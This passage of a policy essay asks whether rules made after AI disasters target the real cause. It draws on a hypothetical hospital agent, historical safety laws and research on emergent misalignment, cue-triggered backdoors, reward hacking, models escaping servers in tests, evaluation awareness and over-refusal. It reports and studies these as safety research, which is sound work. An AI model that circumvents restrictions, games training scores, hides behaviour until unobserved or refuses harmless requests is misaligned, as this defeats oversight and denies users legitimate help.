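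Companies also control much of the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and management decisions that led to it. Outsiders could see the threats but had much less chance to learn what caused them.

A disaster makes this bias worse in one respect. Before the hospital deaths, neither the hospital ban nor a law on training methods could have met a demand for proof of serious harm. Afterwards, the deaths provide that proof for the ban. The appendix supports the law on training methods, but the law's supporters still have to argue that the same method might cause harm in banks or research labs, where nobody has died. A scrupulous legislator could therefore vote for the ban and ask for more research on training methods.

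Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI (such as a ban on hospital agents), from process regulation, which limits how they do it (such as a duty to document how they assess their agents' risks). They think limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They propose fifteen aims, including registration of advanced models even if no one outside the company will use them, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers.

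This seems a good answer to lawmakers who want more evidence, because none of the fifteen aims depends on knowing which AI risk is most serious. But the burden may be larger than Casper and colleagues suggest. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork from registration practically negligible compared with the possible harms, while Amodei complained that early AI laws might produce a lot of pointless compliance work. Which of them is right depends on whether anybody uses the documents.

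### Disasters that people can survive

The arguments so far concern lawmakers, but rules may also be poorly aimed because of the kind of disaster that prompts them. The supplement *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence that turned against humanity would win, leaving nobody to write new rules, so a disaster people survived would probably come from weaker AI. People would then learn about the weaker kind of system and might do nothing about the kind that could kill them.

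The argument is about selection, so a little arithmetic makes it clearer. Let $p$ be the share of serious AI failures that involve a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and $s$ the chance that society survives such a failure. Assume that society survives all the others. Among the survivable disasters, the share that involve the powerful kind is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)}.$$

If a fifth of serious failures involve powerful systems and society survives one in twenty of those, the share is about 1.2 percent. These numbers are invented too. In the supplement's view, $s$ is practically zero, which would make the share practically zero as well.

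The supplement's main example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might then claim that the real danger had always been bad people with AI, and that they must quickly build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might also say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a smarter one. They would then be using the disaster as a reason to build powerful AI faster. The supplement concedes that this may be too cynical.

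Survivable and catastrophic disasters could share causes even if the selection argument is right about which systems produce the survivable ones. A small boiler and a large one can explode because of the same kind of faulty valve. The supplement's reasoning seems to depend on some causes being shared, because it lists the behavior of present-day models as warning signs about more powerful ones. Its examples include Anthropic models that cheated on coding problems and models that tried to escape from their servers in laboratory tests. If these examples are evidence about superintelligence, a survivable disaster with the same cause could be too. The hospital agent's habit of getting around restrictions is a plausible example of such a cause.

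A weaker version of the argument still holds despite this objection. In the bioterror example, the AI helped a human carry out his own plan, so lawmakers would learn little from the attack about systems that pursue their own plans. Powerful systems may also fail in ways that weak ones cannot. An agent that is bad at hiding its actions gets caught and retrained, while a more capable one might behave well until it could get away with something worse. The supplement suggests that AI systems may show no clearly alarming behavior while they are still too weak to be dangerous. This is worrying partly because nobody can fully test it before the stronger systems exist.

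Even a shared cause is useful only if investigators can find it. The supplement compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. Engineers traced the fire to its probable source, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, and found that the pure-oxygen atmosphere had made it worse. NASA later landed astronauts on the moon in six of seven attempts. According to the supplement, AI companies cannot analyze what goes on inside a model this way, so they retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare.

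The investigators in the hospital case did not need to understand how the model worked internally, because the fault was in the training score, which the developer had written and could look up. But a real investigation might find no such obvious mistake in the developer's files. The public would then have a description of what the agent did and several theories about why.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

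The 2026 essay that sets eight conditions for effective action requires an event to be:

1. likely enough to happen at all;
2. timely, so that people can still prevent a catastrophe;
3. visceral, so that it makes an impression;
4. sudden, because people get used to gradual change;
5. unexpected, so that people have to reconsider their beliefs;
6. attributable to AI in the eyes of the public;
7. likely to cause a backlash against further AI development;
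8. matched by a policy response that is already available.

An event could meet the first five conditions and still lead lawmakers to ban AI in hospitals. What they target depends mainly on what the event is attributed to, the backlash, and which responses are available.

In the essay's armed-robot case, the problem is mainly one of attribution, because people blame the police and the manufacturer but not AI development. Small drones have hunted people in Ukraine since 2024, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position with unmanned machines alone. Neither development caused worldwide shock, which might come only when robots confront a crowd in a wealthy democracy. General AI research could have produced the systems that trained those robots' software in simulations, helped engineers design them or operated them directly. But a video of the scene would show only police markings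 and perhaps a manufacturer's logo. Lawmakers would probably pass a law on armed police robots, which would not affect the companies that develop the most advanced models.

Blaming the police may not be mistaken. If officials ordered robots to attack peaceful protesters, the officials did the most serious wrong, and a law that stops police from doing it again would address that wrong. The law would miss catastrophic AI risk, but so would any truthful account of the event that found no fault in the AI. The essay counts accurate blame of the police as a failure because its test is whether the event would slow AI development.

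If AI helped someone design a virus that caused a pandemic, its role could be even harder to establish than the origin of COVID-19, which scientists still disagree about. The company that ran the model might not have kept the conversations, or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. The public might then not see the event as an AI disaster, and lawmakers would naturally respond with rules on laboratories.

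Even people who blame AI for a disaster may want more of it. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 percent, and voters elsewhere might want the same protection for their own soldiers. People may respond similarly to cyberattacks. After Anthropic disrupted a 2025 attack in which its own coding tool did most of the work, it argued that the abilities the attackers used were also crucial for defense. That may be true, but responding to a disaster this way directs money towards defensive products and away from limits on the models.

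However, the backlash condition of widespread hostility to AI is probably necessary for the halt the essay advocates, but not for a better-aimed law on how developers train agents. Airline passengers support strict crash investigations without disliking airplanes, and a hospital director who liked the bed-list agent could have good reasons to support the testing bill.

The condition about available responses depends partly on whether people have already tried the obvious policies and seen them fail. After the hospital deaths, the obvious policy is the ban. If an agent from the same developer then emptied a bank's customer accounts, it would be much harder to claim that the problem was specific to hospitals. A misdirected rule might therefore be a normal first attempt, and the danger would depend on how bad the next disaster was. The essay doesn't specify how many attempts to expect, and it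 grades each type of disaster only roughly, as pass, uncertain or fail.

### Reasons to expect better aim

The August 2026 essay that calls a disaster unnecessary also rejects the comparison with earlier disasters. In its account, politicians could usually wait for those disasters to happen before acting because, unlike with AI, their own lives were not clearly at stake, and some acted only because the public forced them to. According to the essay, once politicians realize that AI is different, they will treat it like a possible war with a rival power. If so, studies of oil spills and school shootings are of little use in predicting how governments will respond to AI.

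This is a reasonable point about motives, but it depends on politicians realizing that the danger applies to them. A senator wouldn't learn from the hospital deaths that her own life was at risk, unless she was a patient in that network. The essay's comparison with nuclear weapons also only partly supports the point. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the details. Politicians who fear for their own lives may act but still choose the wrong rule.

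The other reply is that a visible failure can lead people to the deeper problem if they already know the explanation. The writer who compares waiting for a useful disaster to waiting for cavalry gives a hypothetical example of what happens when they don't. An AI system that runs intensive-care machines decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died, and it kills several thousand people in different hospitals. One hospital reports a power failure, another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on, and some commentators are debating end-of-life care. The writer adds that even prepared people need an event they can recognize quickly and that suggests what to do next.

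The story is invented, and the writer's main real example is her own reaction to ChatGPT, when she already knew a lot about language and computing. Still, the point about preparation fits the research on focusing events fairly well. Kingdon thought such events worked mostly by strengthening ideas people already had, and Superfund passed so soon after Love Canal partly because officials had already been drafting it.

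Other groups besides campaigners for better rules would also have an explanation ready. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that groups often try to broaden or contain an issue after an event. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, supporters of nuclear power argued that the accident was a success because the backup safety systems had worked. The hospital developer could make a similar argument, since staff restored access within two days. That argument would also be easier to explain on television than a training score that counts finished tasks.

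## What happened after earlier disasters

### Banned breeds

British dog law has a close counterpart to the hospital ban. After a spate of widely publicized attacks, Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. Section 1 made it illegal to own, breed, sell or give away four types of dog, chiefly the pit bull terrier, however gently the dog behaved. Section 3 addressed behavior by making it an offence for any dog to be dangerously out of control, but most of the public argument since then has been about the breeds.

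Parliament's Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee reviewed the results 27 years later in *Controlling dangerous dogs* (2018). It reported that hospital admissions for dog attacks had risen from 4,110 in 2005 to 7,461 in 2017. Deaths had also risen, and legal breeds accounted for about 80 percent of London's recorded incidents with out-of-control dogs in 2015–16. The committee concluded that the law was failing to protect people. Defra, the government department responsible for the law, replied that nobody could know how many attacks there would have been without the ban, but this did not convince the committee.

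Logically, Defra had a point, because attacks might have risen even faster without the ban. *English hospital episode data analysis* (Tulloch, Owczarczak-Garstecka and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018, from 6.3 to 15.0 per 100,000 people. But the whole increase was among adults, while the rate among children barely changed. Children mostly live with the same dogs as their parents, so the rise may have had little to do with which breeds people owned. If so, the rise is weak evidence for or against a breed ban.

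The 80 percent figure is ambiguous too. Banned pit bulls made up the other 19 percent or so, and if they were a tiny share of London's dogs, they were unusually dangerous. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, pointed out that nobody had reliable figures on how many dogs there were of each type. That undermines Defra's claim, but without those figures the critics also couldn't show that pit bulls were no more dangerous than other dogs.

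The way the ban identifies dogs is better evidence that it is poorly targeted. Assessors compare a suspected pit bull with a 100-point standard, on which attitude and behavior count for only 10 points, and they ignore its parentage and DNA. The RSPCA had looked after banned dogs that produced three litters. None of the puppies in two of the litters grew up to meet the description of a banned dog, and only half did in the third. An owner who wants a frightening dog can also switch to a legal cross-breed, and one expert told the inquiry that some legal types may be even more powerful than the banned ones.

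Parliament did not extend the law on out-of-control dogs to incidents on private property until 2014, and this less famous gap may have mattered more. Tulloch and colleagues found that, where hospitals recorded the location of an attack, it was a home in 80 percent of adult cases and 91 percent of child cases. The 2014 change had nothing to do with breeds, and Parliament might have made it in 1991 if it had been thinking about where dogs bite people.

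After a further rise in attacks, the British government added a fifth type, the XL Bully, to its list of banned dogs in 2024. A misdirected rule may be normal as a first attempt, but this second attempt came 33 years later and mostly just extended the list. Defra's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026) reports that owners registered more than 57,000 XL Bullies, more than officials had estimated. Official figures still don't break attacks down by type of dog, according to the BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?*.

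This case also gives some support to premise 4, that such rules displace better ones. The UK Centre for Animal Law told the 2018 inquiry that the ban had reassured policymakers and distracted them from better methods. *Fresh demands to protect public after Panorama XL bully scrutiny* (Webb, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a coalition of veterinary and welfare groups. But these groups have opposed the ban for years, and nobody has identified a better law that would have passed without it. Defra has also reconvened a taskforce on responsible ownership of all breeds.

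### Tankers and wells

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 was a much better law. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded by requiring double hulls on tankers, making companies plan for spills, and increasing what they had to pay when spills happened. The amount of oil spilled, particularly from tankers and barges, fell sharply in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2023) attributes at least part of this decline to the Act, and suggests that the threat of liability, which was unlimited in some cases, was an important reason.

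In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. The well released about 168 million gallons of oil, according to a federal court, roughly fifteen times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989. It took almost three months to contain the well. In *The Next Oil Spill* (Lavelle 2011), Terry Garcia, a member of the national commission on the disaster, said that tanker safety had improved after the 1989 spill but that industry and government were "like an army always preparing for the last war". He was also astonished at how little anybody knew about capping a deepwater well.

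Congress already had evidence that wells could cause large spills. In 1979, a blowout at the IXTOC I well in Mexican waters released at least 139 million gallons of oil. The Exxon Valdez spill ranks only 35th among the world's tanker spills since 1967, but it was recent and happened in a beautiful place in the United States.

Congress also had access to a longer analysis in the reports that an Alaska state commission published in February 1990, six months before the Act became law. Plater, who chaired the commission's legal task force, evidently thought the lessons had gone unlearned, because he asked in the subtitle of *Learning From Disasters* (2011) whether reactions to Deepwater Horizon would "finally address" the systemic flaws revealed in Alaska.

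The Act did apply to wells, by making companies pay for their spills. This gave them a reason to prevent any kind of spill, including kinds that Congress had not thought of. But the Act capped an offshore driller's liability for damages at \$75 million, not counting cleanup costs. BP waived the cap and faced damages of tens of billions of dollars. The cap made the incentive too weak, and a higher cap might have fixed that.

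There is no evidence in this history that the tanker rules made blowouts more likely. Companies drilled in deeper water because the remaining oil was there. According to Petroleum News, the commission blamed complacency on a long period without crises and on "remarkable financial returns", not on a belief that Congress had solved the problem. The Act left a large risk in place, but the country was better off with it because it reduced another.

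### Stress tests

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators began testing whether large banks could survive another deep recession. In these stress tests, the Federal Reserve invents a bad economic scenario and estimates how much each bank would lose. The losses in 2008 had come largely from bad mortgages and the securities based on them, so the worst scenarios featured high unemployment and falling house prices. They usually included very low interest rates too, because central banks cut rates in a recession.

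Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because interest rates went up. It had put a large share of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. By the end of 2022, its unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about \$15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. Alarmed customers withdrew \$42 billion in a day. In the Federal Reserve's severe stress-test scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates were very low, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

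The test scenarios were badly chosen for Silicon Valley Bank, but they did not cause anybody to overlook it, because the bank never took the test. In 2018, Congress had raised the size at which banks faced the strictest rules, and the bank's first test was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors as well as weaker rules.

Rising interest rates, like blowouts, were a neglected risk that had already caused a disaster, though not the most recent one. They had ruined many American savings institutions in the early 1980s, and IXTOC had shown what a blowout could do. The stress test is at least easy to correct, because regulators can add a scenario with rising rates without a new law from Congress. The breed ban can be adjusted in a similar way only by changing its list of breeds.

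### Cockpit doors

After September 11, regulators made airlines fit cockpit doors that an intruder could not break down. If the pilots collapsed, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code to open the door, but someone inside could override it. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and his copilot locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

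The new doors protected passengers from hijackers on the assumption that the pilots could be trusted. A warning had come in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his copilot and crashed the plane, killing 33 people. The doors may well still have been worth having, because hijackers who take over an airliner can kill thousands of people on the ground, and nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented.

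The case does show that the formula for the net change in risk, $d - a$, is incomplete. It counts the risk that new rules remove ($a$) and the reduction lost when they displace better rules ($d$), but not the risk that they create, as when a locked door helps a murderous pilot. If $n$ is that new risk, the net change is $d + n - a$, so a rule can increase overall risk even when it displaces no better rule.

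After the Germanwings crash, European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, which was another measure about who was in the cockpit. They relaxed the advice the following year. French investigators examined why the airline had not known that the copilot was seriously ill. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but neither he nor the copilot told the airline. Pilots who admit to such illnesses can lose their licenses and incomes, so the investigators recommended changes to medical confidentiality and financial support for pilots.

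### The pandemic

One argument, based on COVID-19, is that governments may not respond to a warning at all. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares recalled that in early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to work on biological risks as practice. His test was whether they could get gain-of-function research banned. This research makes a pathogen more transmissible or dangerous, often to learn how natural strains might evolve.

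Soares thought this should be much easier than getting governments to act on AI. The research often depends on public money, and in his view only a handful of scientists want to do it. AI has enormous economic interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022, he wrote, the campaigners had achieved almost nothing. He concluded that anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after an AI disaster needs to explain why good advisers would have so much more influence by then.

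Before COVID-19, the United States already had rules for some experiments that make viruses spread more easily. In 2011, news broke that two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. After the uproar, the health department adopted special funding criteria in 2013, but these covered only H5N1 and, soon after, one other bird flu. A scientist who wanted to do the same thing to a coronavirus did not have to meet them. The criteria were misdirected because they applied to particular viruses, when the danger came from the type of experiment.

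Regulation then became better targeted without a pandemic to prompt it. In 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. In 2017, it replaced the pause with a review of proposals to enhance any potential pandemic pathogen. The review still covered only research funded by the health department, but it was no longer limited to a short list of viruses.

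Federal policy has also changed since Soares wrote. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. It also paused federally funded research of this kind in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. The order defines the research by what it does to a pathogen, so it is better targeted than the 2013 criteria. However, it came more than five years after the pandemic began, it restricts funding instead of banning the experiments, and a later president can revoke it. Soares wanted something closer to a worldwide ban, which still does not exist.

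Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to the 2022 post that a government can be good at one thing and bad at an easier one, so COVID-19 was only one example and not overwhelming evidence. He put the remaining chance of sensible action on AI at perhaps 10 percent. Another reader doubted that campaigners had tried hard to reduce biological risks, since nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns they had run or the papers they had written.

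Others cited successes. Governments had prepared for the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000. Under the Nunn–Lugar program, the United States had helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. These examples support the view that governments can act effectively on a forecast. But neither effort followed a disaster of the kind it was meant to prevent, so they offer little evidence of how well governments choose what to regulate after one.

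Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". His examples were chemical weapons, human cloning and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A commenter using the name Mau replied that many countries had strong reasons to want nuclear weapons, yet few have acquired them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and could put pressure on their allies. An AI disaster would need to give some similarly powerful governments the same incentive.

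The failure to ban gain-of-function research after COVID-19 is mainly a case of inaction, so it counts against premise 1, that disasters lead to new rules, and has less to do with premise 2. Governments adopted many rules during the pandemic, but most were meant to slow the outbreak. It is also unusually hard to judge whether a rule is well aimed in this case, because scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. If it spread from wild animals at a market, a ban on gain-of-function research would not have prevented the pandemic, although it might prevent a different one.

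### Rules that reached further

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the air traffic controllers had understood the landing clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

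Regulators ordered airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, whichever airport they are approaching and whatever caused the mistake. A rule about Dulles alone would have been the equivalent of the hospital ban. A confidential system for reporting near misses opened in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than to the agency that can take away their licenses.

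The new rules came quickly, with the one on warning devices announced within weeks of the crash, so haste alone does not explain why the cockpit doors turned out worse. Engineers had already developed the warning device in response to a long series of similar crashes, and it was available when regulators were ready to act, but few people had seriously planned for the crime the doors were meant to prevent.

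Crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, although better aircraft and training also contributed. No crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than a handful of people between February 2009 and January 2025. Then an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing records contained thousands of cases in which helicopters and airliners had come too close in the area, which suggests that collecting reports of near misses does little good unless someone acts on them.

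The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 became serious because a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission that investigated looked beyond the valve and concluded that the basic problems were with people and organizations, including poor training and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. A valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also misread the situation, but the crew at Three Mile Island was never taught the lesson.

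Before the end of 1979, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share what went wrong. Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the next two decades, but it is hard to separate the institute's contribution from the effects of stricter government rules and greater experience. The institute also had failures, and the most embarrassing was at Davis-Besse again. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, damage that inspectors had missed for years.

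### What the better cases had in common

In both industries, the investigators did not work for the operators or the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, cannot write rules or fine anybody, so it has no rules of its own to defend. Investigators could also use recordings and broken parts to reconstruct what had happened, which they cannot yet do nearly as well for an AI system.

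Operators also had a selfish reason to care about one another's safety. Passengers who see a crash may avoid flying with any airline, and another meltdown could have closed every nuclear plant in the country. Most power companies also served separate areas and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes.

Deepwater Horizon had many of these features, but the response was less impressive. An independent commission reported within about six months, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had gone wrong. A temporary government ban on deepwater drilling hurt companies that had nothing to do with BP's well. According to Lavelle, the commission called the disaster a systemic failure and wanted the industry to set up a safety organization separate from the American Petroleum Institute, its main trade association. The institute objected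 that one accident was too little evidence for doubting every company in the business, and then set up its own safety center.

The developer in the hospital case would make the same complaint, and it is sometimes right. Investigators with only one incident to study may find a general cause when one company was simply careless. Near-miss reports help because they show whether other operators have had the same problem. The United incident before the TWA crash was good evidence that the confusion was not one crew's fault.

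### What a handful of cases can prove

These cases show that some rules made after disasters miss the cause and others don't. They can't show how often rules miss it, because people remember the Dangerous Dogs Act and the cockpit doors for their failures. If a country passed 200 safety laws after accidents and 20 of them left a serious danger in place, a writer could fill a book with accurate accounts of those 20 and never mention the other 180.

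*Policy Shock*, a 2017 book by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, systematically compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. It describes responses that range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. That variety makes it hard to defend a single rule about how governments behave after a crisis.

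The comparison also can't show how likely premise 1 is to hold, because Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) chose cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow the crisis. They explain in the final chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they wanted to know how rules change, not whether they do. They also mention that Hurricane Katrina and mass shootings in the United States may have produced no significant change, while a major program against acid rain began in 1990 without a crisis. These judgments depend on what counts as significant, since Congress did pass a law to improve background checks on gun buyers after the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting.

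A fairer test of premise 2 would begin with a list of disasters compiled by someone who didn't know what followed. Researchers would then judge each new rule by the investigators' findings and check what happened over the next 20 years. Even this test would not account for an important feature of catastrophic AI risk, which is that nobody could revise the rules after human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The United States had a chance to revise its oil law after a well blowout exposed a gap, and regulators had a chance to revise the rules on cockpit doors after a copilot used one to lock the captain out.

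## Whether correcting visible AI behavior removes its cause

After a nuclear accident, engineers can remove a faulty valve and see that it is gone. AI developers usually correct bad behavior by training the model further, and afterwards they can see only that the behavior has become rarer in their tests. If its cause remains, a law could make developers correct every visible failure without reducing the larger danger. Premise 3, that what was visible in a disaster is not what would cause a catastrophe, is more plausible if training often leaves the cause in place.

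The cause can lie in the model or in the way a developer trains models. In the hospital case, the agent had a habit of getting around restrictions because its training score counted finished tasks. Further training might remove the habit from that agent. But if the score stayed the same, the developer's next agent would learn the same habit, and the developer's own researchers might use that agent before anyone corrected it. Most of the relevant experiments study the habit.

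### Why retraining can miss the cause

Suppose the developer writes 5,000 examples in which an agent finds a hospital record blocked and asks a manager for permission, and then trains the agent to imitate them. The agent might have learned never to get around restrictions, to ask permission only in hospitals, or to ask only when the obstacle is a blocked record. These rules would lead to different behavior in a bank, but the training does not select between them because they produce the same behavior in all 5,000 examples.

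*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured a similar effect with harmful training data. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on each test question before the training and compared it with the average activity for the harmful examples. Questions whose activity was further from that average drew fewer misaligned answers after the training. The effects of good training seem likely to fade with distance too, though the experiment did not test that.

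Safe behavior may be especially hard to carry over to new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to imitate either a safe teacher or one that did the same tasks without regard to safety. One experiment used a simulated drone, and another used a language model that handled customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder on new tasks.

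Their explanation is that the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes slightly. Moving a drone's destination by a few meters barely changes the shortest route, but the safe route may change a lot if a forbidden area now lies in the way. If $f$ is the function that turns a task $V$ into the best way of doing it, mathematicians measure this sharpness with the Lipschitz constant,

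$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{V_1\neq V_2}\frac{\|f(V_1)-f(V_2)\|}{\|V_1-V_2\|},$$

which is the largest change in the answer per unit of change in the task. Slutzky and colleagues proved that, in a simple class of control problems, this constant can be arbitrarily larger when the system must also withstand disturbances. A function like that is harder to learn from a limited number of tasks. The proof does not cover language models, but the experiment with customer records suggests that they have a similar difficulty.

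### Failures that return with the right cue

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code, for example, also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies, including further training on good behavior.

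Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After that, it almost never gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" But when the researchers added an instruction to format answers like a piece of computer code, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. That rate is small, and a developer could fairly call the second round of training a success.

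Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training worked much less well. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the share rose to 22.3 percent with the coding instruction. In another version, the bad examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. That model answered the standard questions normally, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

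A low rate of this kind can hide a lot of bad answers. Let $q$ be the share of real requests that contain a cue, $r_c$ the rate of misaligned answers with the cue, and $r_0$ the rate without it. The overall rate is

$$q\,r_c+(1-q)\,r_0,$$

but a test with no cues measures only $r_0$. Suppose that $r_0$ is zero, $r_c$ is 22.3 percent and one request in fifty contains a cue. The model would then give about 4,500 misaligned answers per million requests and still pass the test perfectly. (The one in fifty is invented, and real requests would differ from the eight questions.)

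A tester who knew about the insecure code could try a coding prompt, but other cues are very hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that can lead it to claim to be Hitler when a user asks for answers in a certain format. They used a technique called inoculation prompting, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every training example so that the behavior looked like something the user had requested. This nearly eliminated the claims in most runs when the instruction was later absent. With the instruction, the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time, and it still did so a substantial share of the time when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A differently worded training instruction left far fewer triggers.

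Those experiments were small and used deliberately bad data, but Anthropic found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, described in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in other ways. This resembles the hospital case, because the training score had rewarded cheating. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehavior in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A regulator who tested only the chatbot would have missed the remaining misbehavior and approved the model.

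Inoculation prompting did much better in that study. Telling the models during training that cheating was allowed reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique to train its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the technique works by breaking a link the model had learned earlier between cheating and being bad in general. If they are right, it acts on part of the cause, because it changes what a model learns from cheating.

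Developers could also try to remove bad examples before training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested this on data for training agents, which another model had generated under instructions to act harmfully. Deleting the harmful actions did not remove the misalignment that the data produced. The tendency may have survived in the choice of tools or the order of steps, but the study did not establish how. A law requiring developers to remove obviously harmful material from their training data could therefore also miss some of the cause.

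### Evidence that corrections work

Corrections can also change a model's behavior well beyond the examples developers train on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten common failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and mostly corrected much smaller models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

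For each test, Chen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the training closed:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}.$$

A model that improved from 60 to 90 percent would have closed 75 percent of the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests per failure, and this mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

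All ten failures became rarer. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, and that sycophancy was the hardest to reduce. The improvement also appeared on a test that the agents did not know about and in models up to 4.7 times as large. For almost every failure, it also appeared in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behavior. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that retraining only teaches a model to pass a particular test. A separate study, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

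The study by Chen and colleagues does not show that correcting one failure corrects others. They chose each unseen test to probe the same mechanism as the tests the agents worked on. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, and warn that a fix for one may not work for the other. Correcting one failure can also make another worse, so when they had an agent correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they made it work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one. The agent closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

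The corrections also carried over to other tests much less well when the agents had only one test to work on. Chen and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the test the agents were trying to improve. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0 percent and minus 11.9 percent, meaning the model got worse on the second. The results for jailbreaks were similar, though some methods scored well by making the model refuse far too many requests. One model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests.

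A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Because of this concern, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more aware of being evaluated, and they want new tests that are harder for models to recognize. A rule that relies on tests has the same weakness, because a pass may show only how the model behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

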